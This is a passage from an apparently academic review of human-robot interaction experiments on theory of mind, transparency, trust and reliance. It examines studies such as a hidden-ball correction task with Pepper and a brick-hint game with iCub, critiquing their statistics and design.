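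The lack of significant differences is only weak evidence that transparency has no effect on trust. The groups averaged about 27 people. By the formula used earlier for the Price Game, a study with groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about d = 0.75 or larger. The researchers report planning for an effect of d = 0.25, which would take about 250 people per group. The results also do not show that people trusted C2 more than C1, because that difference was not significant.

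Participants did rate C1 as more competent than C3 (p = 0.005) and C4 (p = 0.003) on another questionnaire. Performance trust is largely about whether a robot is capable, so one would expect it to follow the same pattern, and a larger sample might have shown that it did.

A much larger study did find an effect of transparency on trust. Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, showed 901 people a video of Pepper behaving either more transparently or less transparently. Those who saw the more transparent version had higher performance trust (d = 0.73) and moral trust (d = 0.38). Reliably detecting an effect of d = 0.38 would take about 110 people per group, four times as many as in the tidying study.

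The 2024 study also gives reason to doubt how the tidying study measured transparency. Its researchers, three of whom also worked on the tidying study, warn that single questions do not capture such a complex idea. They developed a 26-item questionnaire covering illegibility, explainability and predictability. The tidying study used one question for each aspect of transparency and did not ask how good the robot's explanations were, although explanations were a large part of the difference between the four robots.

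People can also understand what a robot does without considering it honest. The MDMT has its own transparency items, on which participants rate how transparent, genuine, sincere and candid the robot is. In the tidying study, these ratings correlated only weakly with the combined score for legibility, predictability and expectability (r = 0.253, or about 6% of the variation).

### Tracking beliefs, or just passing on news?

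C1 and C2 differed from C3 and C4 both in whether they took account of beliefs and in whether they told participants about the swap, so participants may simply have appreciated being told. A robot with no model of anyone's beliefs could have revealed the swap by describing what it found ("There's a ball here"), but the study didn't include such a robot.

An earlier experiment from the Naples group suggests that this matters. In *Using Theory of Mind in Explanations for Fostering Transparency in Human-Robot Interaction*, Angelopoulos, Imparato and colleagues showed 143 people a video of a robot fetching a drink that was no longer where the viewer had last seen it. One robot gave no explanation. Another said it had to get the drink and afterwards explained, "The drink was in the living room." A third also took account of what the viewer knew, explaining, "The drink was not in the kitchen but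 was in the living room."

Both robots that explained themselves scored higher on legibility, predictability and expectability than the silent one, but taking account of the viewer's knowledge brought no further improvement. Of six comparisons between the two explaining robots, only one was significant, and it favoured the simpler explanation (one-sided p = 0.039; a two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.08). The researchers suggest that the longer explanation may have been harder to process or seemed redundant.

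The simpler explanation also corrected the viewer's false belief, because anyone told that the drink was in the living room can work out that it was not in the kitchen. Tracking beliefs would help more if a robot had many things to report and had to choose the one the person did not know. The robot did not have to make such a choice for the drink or the two toys.

### No test of reliance

The tidying study cannot show whether people made better use of the robot's advice. Participants with C2, C3 or C4 had nothing to decide after first choosing a side. Those with C1 heard about the swap and could act on it by sending the robot to the other side. The researchers interpret this decision as a sign of trust in one of their simulated scenarios, but they do not report how many real participants made it.

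Even that number would not measure appropriate reliance, because the robot's report was always true. The researchers could have tested this by having the robot sometimes mistake a round cushion for the ball and letting participants check through a brief gap in the fog.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also conclude that a robot that considers beliefs and desires "mitigates false beliefs". Before the fog came down, they tested where participants thought the toys were, but they report no such test afterwards. Participants only rated how much the robot had helped them understand the changes. People who heard about the swap very likely updated their beliefs, but the study does not show how many did so or whether some distrusted what they heard.

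The researchers acknowledge that people may respond differently to a robot in the same room. The group has since run an in-person experiment, described in *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (Hellou, Cangelosi and colleagues, 2025).

### Did the explanations match the robot's reasoning?

Research on explainable AI aims to make the reasoning of AI systems understandable to people. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, a short paper from December 2025, argues that if robots with theory of mind are supposed to explain themselves, researchers should judge their explanations by the standards of that field. It applies seven criteria to eight studies, including the tidying study:

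- *parsimony*: the explanation is short and simple
- *plausibility*: it makes sense to people
- *coverage*: the system can give one in every relevant case
- *fidelity*: it reflects how the system really reached its decision
- *continuity*: it holds up when the input changes slightly
- *consistency*: the same case produces the same explanation
- *efficiency*: it is practical to compute and to apply to other systems

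None of the eight studies met the criteria for coverage or fidelity. The tidying study met the other five, which put it joint first.

Those five passes mean little because the paper's scoring rules are crude. Any study with at least 100 participants passes on both continuity and consistency, and the tidying study exceeded that threshold by ten participants. But the number of participants cannot show whether an explanation would stay the same if the situation changed slightly. Any experiment on people passes on parsimony and plausibility, whatever the participants thought of the explanations.

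The fidelity result is also debatable. Under the paper's rule, a study addresses fidelity if it examines the model's internal reasoning, and Angelopoulos and colleagues did plot their program's estimates of beliefs and preferences step by step. But the underlying criticism is fair, because they did not check whether the robot's explanations matched those estimates, which is what fidelity means.

C3 announced that it was picking up the object the participant had suggested, even though the toy in front of it was probably not the one they had in mind. A participant who believed this would have misunderstood both what the robot was doing and what it knew about their wishes. Ratings of how understandable a robot seems cannot detect this error, because a false explanation can be easy to follow.

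The same paper cites the tidying study as its evidence that people regard robots that reason about human beliefs as more trustworthy. This overstates the result, since the robot that considered both beliefs and desires gained no significant advantage in trust.

A robot can explain itself faithfully without including everything it has computed. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026) had 25 people share control of an assistive robot that inferred their goal. Feedback about the inferred goal increased agreement between the robot and its user and reduced corrections. Displaying the probabilities of all the possible goals did not consistently improve agreement or trust.

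## A robot that corrects a false belief: the hidden-ball task

The tidying study left open whether people believe a robot that tells them the toys have moved. Members of the same group tested this in person in *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025). They had 98 people at the University of Manchester look for hidden balls with a Pepper robot, after an experimenter had secretly swapped two of them. Pepper tried to correct the resulting false belief with 50 of the participants, and 42 of them refused the correction even though it was right.

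### Three balls in three boxes

Each participant drew one of six slips of paper, which gave an order for three colours, such as green, blue, red. Pepper had to work out this order from the participant's requests. The experimenter put a red, a green and a blue ball into three boxes while the participant watched, then sent the participant out of the room to fill in a questionnaire. While the participant was out, the experimenter swapped two of the balls.

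Back at the table, the participant asked for the balls in the order on the slip, and Pepper answered by pointing to a box. If the participant objected that the ball was somewhere else, one version of the robot explained that they were mistaken, and they could accept or dismiss this correction. The other version, used with 48 participants, went along with the participant's choice. At the end, Pepper announced the order it had recorded, which revealed whether the pair had succeeded.

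### How Pepper decided what to do

Pepper chose its actions with a Bayesian network, the type of model that Goodman and colleagues used for the Sally–Anne scene. The table shows the values of the network's seven variables at the first request in one example. In this example, the balls go in as red, green, blue from left to right, and the experimenter then swaps red and green.

| Variable | What it represents | Value in the example |
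|---|---|---|
| Human belief | Where the participant thinks the balls are | Red, green, blue |
| World | Where the balls really are | Green, red, blue |
| Object asked | The ball the participant wants | Green |
| Robot feedback | Pepper's previous gesture | None yet |
| Robot action | Point left, middle or right, or correct the belief | Point left |
| Human feedback | Whether the participant agrees | No |
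| Updated belief | Where the participant now thinks the balls are | Red, green, blue |

Pepper's action depends on the first four variables, which have 6 × 6 × 3 × 4 = 432 possible combinations. For each combination, the network stores a probability for each of the four actions. The researchers trained it on simulated data covering all the situations they expected.

Suppose the slip says green, blue, red. The participant asks for the green ball, and Pepper points to the left box, where it now is. The participant objects, having seen the ball go into the middle box. This belief is now false, so Pepper corrects it. If the participant accepts the correction, Pepper records green. If they dismiss it, Pepper accepts their choice of the middle box, which holds the red ball, and records red. The blue ball has not moved, so the second request causes no disagreement. At the end, Pepper announces green,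 blue, red if the participant accepted the correction, and red, blue, green if they refused it. The compliant robot skips the correction and also announces red, blue, green.

According to the researchers' description, both robots began by pointing to a box, and the participant could object to either. The main difference between the groups was therefore whether Pepper followed the objection with a correction.

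As in the tidying study, all participants had the same false belief, so the network had little to infer about their beliefs. A robot that tracked only where the balls were could have given the same correction.

### Neither robot won more trust

After the task, participants answered three questions about the robot's apparent theory of mind and completed two questionnaires, one about its social attributes and the other, the MDMT, about trust. None of the ratings differed significantly between the two groups.

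| Rating | Test result | p |
|---|---|---|
| Took the participant's initial belief into account | U = 1200 | 1.0 |
| Helped the participant understand the change | U = 1288.5 | 0.52 |
| Followed the participant's instructions | U = 1027.5 | 0.19 |
| Warmth | t(96) = 0.322 | 0.748 |
| Competence | t(96) = 1.091 | 0.278 |
| Discomfort | U = 1212.5 | 0.932 |
| Performance trust | t(96) = 0.783 | 0.436 |
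| Moral trust | t(96) = 0.316 | 0.753 |

In the first row, neither group tended to give higher ratings than the other. Pairing each of the 50 participants in one group with each of the 48 in the other gives 2,400 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the participant from the first group gave the higher rating, with ties counting as half, and here it is 1,200, exactly half the total. This is odd, because only one robot told participants that their belief was wrong. The wording may partly explain it, since "took into consideration your initial belief" could also describe a robot that did as it was told.

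The null results on trust rule out a large effect but not a moderate one. Hellou and colleagues write that their sample could detect an effect of d = 0.25 with 80% power, but groups of this size have that power only for effects of about d = 0.57 or larger, according to the formula used for the Price Game. The groups differed by about 0.16 standard deviations in performance trust, and the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.56.

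The refusals also made a difference in trust harder to detect. The 42 people who dismissed the correction should have ended with the same wrong order as those with the compliant robot, so the average trust scores mostly compare people who failed the task with other people who failed it. The researchers also meant to study task success, but they report no success rates. If every session followed the sequences they list, eight people with the correcting robot got the right order and nobody with the compliant robot did.

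A correct robot can also look faulty to someone with a false belief. If a participant is certain that the green ball is in the middle box and Pepper points to the left one, Pepper seems to have made a mistake. de Visser, Krueger and Topoglu (2026) had 50 people talk and make joint decisions with Pepper, and found that its errors made people more suspicious of it, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner. A participant who cannot see into the boxes cannot tell such an error from a valid correction.

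A robot's correction is easier to appreciate when the false belief is someone else's. In the user study for *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, participants rated videos of the robot Pepper in three scenarios. The published statistics suggest there were 80 participants. In one scenario, Bob takes Alice's phone charger while she sits with her back to it, and Pepper fetches her a spare. In all three, viewers rated Pepper higher than a version with deficient theory of mind at recognising, predicting and adapting to what people think, and at being helpful (p < 0.001 for each rating). But the false belief was Alice's, so viewers did not have to give up a belief of their own to see that Pepper was right. The study did not measure trust.

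### Why eight out of fifty is under-reliance

Eight of 50 people (16%) accepted the robot's correction. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 8% to 29%, so even at the upper end, fewer than a third of people would accept it.

This is under-reliance because participants began with a wrong belief, received correct advice and kept their original belief. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* calls this outcome "incorrect self-reliance". In Schemmer and colleagues' terms, relative AI reliance was 16%. Relative self-reliance is unknown because Pepper never tried to correct a true belief, so the same people might have been very good at resisting wrong advice.

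Under-reliance describes the outcome, not the quality of the participant's reasoning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a participant is 95% sure the balls are still where they saw them go. They also think that Pepper would report a swap 80% of the time if one had happened and 20% of the time if none had. After hearing the correction, they should believe in the swap with a probability of

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 17%

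A sensible person with these assumptions would reject the correction and keep their false belief. To give Pepper's word as much weight as their own memory, they would need to think the robot was about 95% reliable.

Personal memory may also explain why people gave way much more often in other experiments. At the Barcelona festival, three-quarters of participants changed their answer when the robot objected, but most had only been guessing at a book's publication date. UC Merced's 2024 report *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes simulated life-or-death decisions in which about two-thirds of people let a robot change their minds, although its advice was random and the researchers had warned them it could be wrong.

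*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) provides a sharper contrast because its robot did contradict a memory. The study showed 176 people a video in which a healthcare robot says it is time for the 4 pm medication, but the user remembers 5 pm. When participants were asked to decide as if they were the user, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered time. But the memory belonged to a fictional character, and a remembered medication time is easier to doubt than the location of a ball you have just seen go into a box.

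### The reasons participants gave

Some participants in the hidden-ball task said they were "surprised and suspicious" when Pepper tried to correct them. Others trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several said Pepper would have been more convincing if it had explained in detail what might have happened. The researchers do not report how many people gave each reason.

Trusting the experimenter was reasonable but led to the wrong answer. The participant had watched the experimenter place the balls and heard nothing about moving them, so believing Pepper meant accepting that the experimenter had played a trick. A correction can be much more persuasive when a second source supports it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with two AI advisers. They switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both AIs gave it, but only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed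 and one was correct.

The request for an explanation points to a gap in the correction. Participants knew they had left the room, but not that anyone had touched the balls while they were away. If a reminder of their absence raised a participant's initial estimate of the probability of a swap from 5% to 30%, with the other numbers unchanged, the correction would raise it to 63%. Accepting the correction would then be the better choice.

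### The eight who accepted

The eight people who accepted the correction scored Pepper an average of 1.75 points higher on moral trust than the 42 who refused it (p < 0.05). The difference between these eight and the group with the compliant robot was just short of significant (p = 0.053). Hellou and colleagues suggest that successfully correcting a false belief may increase moral trust.

The comparison cannot show this, because people were randomly assigned a robot but decided for themselves whether to believe it. People who already trusted robots were probably more likely to accept the correction and to give high trust scores afterwards. Those who accepted it often cited society's trust in technology or the precision of technology, views they would have held before they met Pepper. The eight who accepted the correction also heard Pepper announce the right order at the end, so they may have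 been rating a robot that had succeeded, while the others were rating one that had failed.

The average for all 50 participants does not show whether accepting the correction raised trust either. If accepting it added 1.75 points to the trust of eight people, the group's average would rise by only 0.28, too little to detect reliably in a sample this size. Before the task, a questionnaire asked participants for their opinions about robots. Comparing the eight's answers with those of the other 42 could have shown whether the two groups already differed, but the researchers do not report this comparison.

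The researchers also overinterpret another difference. The eight rated Pepper higher than the 42 did on how well it followed their instructions (p = 0.006), which the researchers interpret as a better opinion of its mental capacities. But a robot can follow instructions without any theory of mind, as the compliant one did. The three groups (those who accepted the correction, those who refused it and those with the compliant robot) did not differ significantly on whether Pepper had considered their belief (p = 0.16), or on warmth or competence. These results give little support to the abstract's claim that those who trusted the correction found Pepper "more socially attuned".

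### No comparison for the 16%

The experiment does not show whether theory of mind makes people more or less willing to accept a correction, because the compliant robot did not offer one. Perhaps 16% would have accepted the same information from any machine, or perhaps only 5% would have and Pepper's attention to their belief tripled the figure. That attention may also have made people less willing to accept the correction, since people generally dislike being told they are mistaken.

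A better comparison would be a robot that says "The green ball is in the left box" without mentioning what the participant believes. Both robots would give the same correct advice, so any difference in acceptance would come from the reference to the person's belief. The researchers would need about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in acceptance from 16% to 30%. They would also need some sessions without a swap in which the robot wrongly insisted that one had happened, because otherwise a robot that people always believed would look ideal.

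### More persuasive, or easier to check?

Hellou and colleagues conclude that a robot should correct false beliefs in a persuasive manner, and they propose several changes:

- showing participants a video beforehand in which Pepper passes or fails a Sally–Anne test
- having Pepper say that it saw the experimenter swap the balls while the participant was filling in the questionnaire
- giving people more time with the robot
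- adding questionnaires on the robot's apparent mental states and transparency

They argue that such videos have worked before, citing the investment game and the 2022 maze experiment, which shares a co-author with their own. According to their summary, participants in the maze experiment perceived the robots with theory of mind as more reliable, which its abstract does not mention. But a video shown in advance cannot help anyone work out whether a particular correction is right. If it made people more willing to believe Pepper in general, they would also accept more of its mistakes.

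More time with the robot could help people judge it if they found out after each correction whether the robot had been right. The proposed eyewitness account is better than the video because it explains how the participant's belief could have become false and how Pepper knows. It also gives participants something to ask the experimenter about. But if they cannot check the account, a false one would be just as convincing as a true one. In the example above, a participant would reach 63% whether or not anyone had touched the balls.

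An account of what happened may also make people doubt the robot. In half of the videos that Wang and colleagues showed, the robot explained the mismatch in medication times with system records, including a change made on an iPad through a family sharing account. With the records, 22% of viewers blamed the user's memory or another user mistake, compared with 50% without them, and 35% thought someone else had altered the robot's information, compared with 5%. Among those who blamed the user, 87% followed the robot, compared with 34% of those who suspected someone else. Overall, however, the records made no significant difference to how many viewers followed the robot (63% with them and 73% without, among those who chose one of the two times). Both kinds of explanation could help people decide what to believe, but mentioning a swapped ball makes the robot more persuasive because it gives people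 a reason to doubt their memory, while mentioning an edited schedule gives them a reason to doubt the robot's data.

Giving people evidence they can check would work better than trying to persuade them. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions mainly when they help people verify the advice, and that otherwise they tend to increase trust whether or not the AI is right. The results of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* fit this argument.

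In the hidden-ball task, checking would have meant opening a box, and the researchers excluded one participant who did this too early because it spoiled the procedure. Their example of why robots should correct false beliefs is a cook who is about to put salt in a cake because someone has mixed up the containers. That cook could check by tasting a pinch, so the 84% refusal rate probably overstates how often people would act on a false belief in a kitchen, where a robot only has to make them doubtful enough to check.

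When people cannot look for themselves, a robot could show them what it has seen. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) recommends that robots giving information show a photograph of the workspace, state how confident they are and let users verify the result. Pepper could have displayed a picture of the open boxes on its tablet. This might not raise its questionnaire scores. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more tended to say they relied on the AI less, while those who used its explanations more said they relied on it more. Lower reliance is not a problem if people are relying on the evidence instead.

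The robot should be open to evidence too, since its own record may be out of date. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) warns that a robot that treats every user correction as valid may only exchange one error for another. The compliant Pepper did worse, since it pointed to the right box and then switched to the participant's wrong answer. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that handles some disagreements by looking again. If the robot says it has not located a green mug and the user replies that there is one on the counter, the system checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it adds the mug to its records on the user's word. For other disagreements, such as whether a microwave is open, it accepts the user's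 word without checking. In the hidden-ball task, that rule would have replaced Pepper's correct record with the false belief of each of the 42 people who refused to be corrected.

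## Hints chosen from the person's point of view: effects on performance and opinion

Participants in the hidden-ball task all had the same false belief, as did those in the tidying study by Angelopoulos and colleagues, where a robot told people about a swap. A model of the person is more useful when people lack different pieces of information, or when a robot can give only one hint at a time and must choose the most helpful one. Such help could improve people's decisions even if it doesn't increase their trust in the robot.

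### A tower of coloured bricks

Matarese, Rea and Sciutti (2022), in *Perception is Only Real When Shared*, tested this idea with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. The player builds a tower of up to five Lego bricks, one per round, to score as many points as possible. Red and white bricks are worth 10 points, green 8, yellow and black 6, blue and orange 4, and pink 3. No brick may be worth more than the one below it.

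Eight bricks lie on the table between the player and iCub. Small screens hide two of them from the player and two others from the robot. In each round, the player studies the table for 15 seconds, iCub silently looks at one brick as a hint, and the player then takes a brick.

The robot had two versions. Both always looked at one of the most valuable bricks they could see, and they differed only when two bricks tied for most valuable. The partner-aware robot then chose the brick that would give the player the most information about what the player could not see. The score-only robot followed its own list of bricks, which led it to the other one.

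Suppose a player has followed every hint so far and has two red bricks and two green ones. One brick remains to be placed, and these are left on the table:

| Brick | Points | Player can see it | Robot can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yellow bricks | 6 each | Yes | No |
| Blue brick in the open | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Blue brick behind a screen | 4 | No | Yes |

The partner-aware robot looks at the blue brick in the open. It would have looked behind the screen if it had seen anything better there, so the player can infer that the screened brick is worth 4 at most and take a yellow one. The score-only robot looks at the screened brick. The player learns only that this brick is worth at least as much as the blue one in the open, so it could be green, yellow, black, blue or orange. If these five colours are equally likely, it is worth 5.6 points on average, slightly less than the yellow brick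 in plain view.

Both robots therefore recommend a brick worth 4 to someone who can see one worth 6. A player who follows every hint from either robot scores 40 points, and one who rejects only the last hint scores 42.

The other two test situations were the reverse of this one. The robot could see a top-value brick that was hidden from the player, while another of equal value stood in the open. The partner-aware robot looked first at the hidden brick, and the score-only robot at the open one.

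Matarese and colleagues recruited 22 people and excluded two who had misunderstood the instructions. The remaining 20 each played four games, two with each version of the robot.

| Situation | Good outcome | Partner-aware robot | Score-only robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the end | Player takes a yellow brick the robot cannot see | 84% | 38% |
| First brick | Player gets the hidden red brick within two moves | 95% | 48% |
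| Mid-game | Player gets the hidden green brick within two moves | 100% | 62% |

The researchers report significant differences in all three situations (p = 0.02 near the end and p < 0.001 in the other two). They tested the choices as if each came from a different person, although every player met both robots. The differences are large enough that this probably does not change the conclusion.

A more serious problem affects the first-brick and mid-game results. If a player took the open brick first, the partner-aware robot looked at the hidden one again in the next round. That player therefore got two hints towards the hidden brick, while players with the score-only robot got one. Some of the improvement may come from repeating the hint.

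The result near the end has a different weakness, which is that the partner-aware robot may have helped mainly because it recommended something the player could check. A player who sees the robot look at a blue brick needs only to notice that yellow is worth more. Matarese and colleagues believe instead that players reasoned about what the robot knew of their view.

The score-only robot was also an unusually weak comparison. The researchers acknowledge that it behaved as the opposite of the partner-aware robot, when a fairer version would have chosen at random between tied bricks. They simulated 1,000 games with such a robot, using the success rates of their real players. Near the end of the game, the gap shrank from 46 percentage points to 16 (80% against 64%). For the first brick, it shrank from 47 points to 19. For the mid-game situation, they report 100% against 59%, but the 59% looks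 like a mistake, because a robot that chose well half the time should have produced about 80%.

After each pair of games, players rated the robot's likeability, intelligence, animacy and resemblance to a human, and how close they felt to it. None of these ratings differed significantly between the two versions. Players did feel closer to iCub after playing than before (p = 0.01), whichever version they had played with. With 20 people, the study could reliably detect only fairly large differences in opinion, and it included no trust questionnaire. Still, the experimenter had told players before each session that a new program was running, which gave them a reason to look for a difference.

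### Better advice or greater trust?

A robot that models its partner can improve decisions in two ways. Its advice may be better because it supplies what the partner lacks, or the partner may accept more of it. The table shows a hypothetical group of people who disagree with a robot on 100 two-choice questions. They cannot tell good suggestions from bad, so they accept both equally often.

| | Right suggestions | Acceptance rate | Correct final answers |
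|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 60% | 50 |
| Better advice, same trust | 70 | 60% | 54 |
| Same advice, greater trust | 50 | 80% | 50 |
| Better advice and greater trust | 70 | 80% | 62 |

Greater trust does not lead to more correct answers here unless the advice improves. If only 40 suggestions were right, greater trust would reduce the number of correct answers from 48 to 44.

Advice can also improve by making it easier for people to judge, even if it isn't right more often. In the brick game, for example, the two robots always recommended bricks of equal value, so neither was more accurate, but the partner-aware robot's hints left players better informed.

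The situation near the end of the game is especially useful for distinguishing better advice from greater trust, because both robots gave bad hints. Greater trust in the partner-aware robot would have led more players to take a blue brick, but far fewer did, and players' scores improved. This looks like an increase in what Schemmer and colleagues call relative self-reliance. The exact figure cannot be calculated because the researchers did not record players' first choices, but players with either robot had equally good bricks in view.

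The design also kept the robot's manner constant. iCub did not explain itself or comment on anyone's mind, so the players could respond only to where it looked and in what order. In the book-date game, Rossi and colleagues varied theory of mind and accuracy separately, which also helps to separate trust from the quality of the advice. But noticing the actor's lie did not change what TIAGo told participants in the final round, so the experiment could not show a benefit from better-chosen help.

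### A memory game at a technology fair

Andriella and colleagues built a robot that adapts both how much help it gives and what that help contains. Visitors to a technology fair played the game Memory on a laptop, turning over two cards at a time to find 12 matching pairs. A Furhat robot, which has an animated human-like face, sat beside the screen and gave hints.

The first layer of its program decides how much to help. Before each flip, it can stay silent, name a column, name a row or name the exact card. It chooses based on the stage of the game, the last help it gave and the result of the last flip, which together make 48 possible situations. The researchers trained it by Q-learning, in which a program tries actions and learns how much reward to expect from each one in each situation. The training games used a simulated player with an imperfect memory. The rewards generally favoured finding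 pairs in few flips and with little help, because constant hints would make the game boring.

The second layer chooses the hint. It keeps a tally of the cards the player has turned over. If someone keeps turning over the same shark, for example, the program treats this as a sign that they are looking for the other one. It can then point them to a useful card and give a reason, such as "You have clicked shark several times." This is a very simple theory of mind, a rule for guessing a player's intentions from their past moves.

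The comparison robot used the same first layer to decide how much to help. But when it gave a hint about the first card of a turn, it picked the location at random and gave no reason. Its hints about the second card were as correct as the other robot's but also came without a reason.

Andriella and colleagues analysed 56 players, 28 with each robot, after excluding four whose performance was far from the average. They report nearly every difference as significant, but their p-values appear to come from one-sided tests. For example, they give p = 0.17 for one rating with t = 0.93, which fits a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.36. The last column below gives approximate two-sided p-values calculated from their published statistics.

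| Measure | Robot with theory of mind | Comparison robot | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns to finish | 55 | 58 | 0.09 |
| Time to finish | 159 s | 187 s | 0.05 |
| Help received per turn (score) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| First-card hints followed | 92% | 86% | 0.01 |
| Hints that led to a match | 30% | 24% | 0.05 |
| Rated as adapting to the player's thoughts | 15 | 13 | 0.04 |
| Rated as predicting them | 12 | 11 | 0.06 |
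| Rated as recognising them | 14 | 12 | 0.09 |

The evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The researchers ran ten tests and did not correct for multiple comparisons because the study was exploratory. None of the differences would be significant at the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.005. But the differences are all in the same direction, and the players with the theory-of-mind robot did at least as well with less help.

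Players accepted 86% of the comparison robot's hints, even though it picked them at random. Such hints were not exactly wrong, because every card has a partner somewhere, but they gave players little reason to turn over one card rather than another. Following them did almost no harm, which probably explains why most players did. Because acceptance was already so high, the increase to 92% is weak evidence that players had learned when to listen.

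A rough calculation can separate the effect of more useful hints from the effect of players following more of them. With the comparison robot, players followed 86% of hints and 24% of all hints led to a match, so about 28% of the followed hints did (24 divided by 86). If players with the other robot had followed 92% of equally useful hints, about 26% of all hints would have led to a match. The actual figure was 30%. Following more hints would therefore explain less than two percentage points of the six-point increase, and more useful hints would explain more than four. This assumes that the two published averages describe the same set of hints, which is not entirely clear, and the increase itself may be due to chance.

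Even if players did get more out of each hint, the choice of card may not be the reason. Hearing the robot say "You have seen both locations" could jog a player's memory whichever card it then named. The researchers acknowledge that players may have responded to the explanations rather than to theory of mind, but reply that players rated the robot higher on adapting to, predicting and recognising their thoughts. However, a robot that comments on someone's earlier moves is likely to get higher ratings on those questions whether or not it uses the moves to choose its hints.

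The study's data could partly settle whether players did better because of the robot's explanations or because of its choice of card. Second-card hints had the same content in both groups and differed only in whether the robot gave a reason. If players with the theory-of-mind robot also did better after those hints, the explanations contributed. If they did better only after first-card hints, the choice of card would be a more likely cause, though explanations might still matter more for the first card. The paper does not report results for the two kinds of hint separately. The study also did not measure trust, as the researchers point out, so the higher rate of following hints is evidence about reliance only.

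### Deciding when to say nothing

A robot that sees something its partner has missed must decide whether to mention it. In *Theory of Mind Based Assistive Communication in Complex Human Robot Cooperation*, Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange (2021) argue that telling people everything would annoy and distract them, because they already know some of it and do not need the rest at that moment. Their method selects messages by estimating what the person believes and how relevant the missing information is.

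In a simplified form, the robot should speak if

(chance that the person does not know) × (cost of not knowing) > (cost of interrupting)

Suppose an interruption delays a cook by two seconds, and failing to notice that the rice has run out would delay them by ten. If the robot estimates an 80% chance that the cook has not noticed, speaking would save eight seconds on average, which is more than the two-second interruption, so the robot should speak. If the chance were only 5%, speaking would save half a second on average, so the robot should keep quiet. It should also keep quiet if the cook no longer needs the rice, however likely they are to be wrong about it.

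The researchers built the method into a communication assistant and tested it with people who made sushi together with a robot. They designed the task to be difficult and to leave people unaware of something useful at times. Participants who had the assistant recovered from these lapses much earlier than those who received no information.

A comparison with silence shows, unsurprisingly, that information helps people who are missing something. It does not show that the robot needs a model of the person, because an assistant that announced everything might have helped people recover just as early. The researchers also report that their method balanced interruptions better than other approaches. This comparison comes closer to testing whether the advice was better chosen, provided the other approaches had the same facts to share.

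In *ProToM*, Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared ways of choosing feedback for agents that share a simulated environment, including one based on the cooking game *Overcooked*. Their system uses theory of mind to choose feedback that encourages the agents to help one another. It achieved a higher success rate and shorter completion times than the alternatives, and human users consistently preferred it. Large language models gave feedback that was less well timed or less suited to the situation. Because the other systems also gave feedback, the better performance reflects the content and timing of the feedback, not just its presence. Users' preference is a separate finding, and people could prefer an adviser without being any better at spotting its mistakes.

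### Telling people or changing the situation

A robot can also help someone with a false belief by changing the world so that their plan works. *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, the study in which Pepper fetched Alice a spare phone charger, describes a program that can do either. The program keeps a list of facts and a separate list of each person's beliefs, and it updates a person's list only if they could have noticed the change. It then infers the person's goal and their probable plan, and checks whether that plan would actually work.

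In the kitchen scenario, Alice puts a bowl in one cabinet and leaves, and Bob moves it to another. When Alice returns and takes out some soup, Pepper infers that she will want the bowl and tells her where it is. In the corridor scenario, Bob is about to tell Alice a secret about Eve's birthday party. He thinks Eve has gone, but she is standing just outside, so Pepper closes the door.

The differences in ratings mentioned earlier were large. A randomly chosen viewer of the robot with theory of mind would have rated it more helpful than a randomly chosen viewer of the deficient version rated theirs about 80% of the time in the charger scenario, 86% in the kitchen and 78% in the corridor (counting ties as half). But the researchers staged the physical help by programming Pepper's arm movements in advance, pausing the recording to put the charger in its hand, and closing the door themselves.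 Viewers also had no decision to make, so the study cannot separate better advice from greater trust.

In *Resolving Misconceptions about the Plans of Agents via Theory of Mind*, Shvo, Klassen and McIlraith (2022) did ask people to make decisions with such help. They gave 40 online participants the role of an emergency worker with a virtual assistant. They first told participants that the supply tent was at the east end of the base, when it was at the west end, and none made a workable plan. After the assistant gave the correct location, all 40 did. In a second scenario, the share of participants who correctly predicted a teammate's plan rose from 5% to 95% (p < 0.001).

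All 40 accepted the correction, whereas only eight of 50 people believed Pepper about the hidden balls. Participants in the online study had never seen the tent. They had only read one statement about it and then another, so they had no memory of the tent to rely on and little reason to prefer the first statement. The assistant was also always right, and there was no competing source of advice. Anyone who accepted every message would have got a perfect score, so the study shows that people can use a relevant fact but doesn't show whether they can judge advice.

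In their program, Shvo and colleagues assume that each agent expects others to believe what it tells them, so the assistant treats the misconception as resolved once it has given the tent's location. A robot with this assumption would have been wrong about 42 of the 50 people in the hidden-ball task. To correct its error, it would have needed to watch what they did next and revise its estimate of their beliefs.

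Changing the situation avoids this problem, because the person does not have to believe anything. Pepper could have made the participant's belief true again by swapping the two balls back while the participant was out of the room. But in the researchers' planning examples, this kind of help usually took more steps than a message. It also gives the person less chance to object. Alice can ignore a message from Pepper about a charger she does not need, but if Pepper shuts a door that Bob wanted open, he has to reopen it.

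Testing whether people can tell good help from bad would require a robot that sometimes misunderstands. In the simulations for *Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind*, one version of the robot had false beliefs of its own and could send a simulated person to the wrong room. An experiment with real people could include the same fault. It could also give some participants messages that the robot had chosen for someone else, in the same words and voice. If people did better with messages chosen for them, the fit between message and person would explain the difference. They would be trusting the robot too much if they also followed its directions to the wrong room more often.

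## Robots and AI advisers that estimate how much they are trusted

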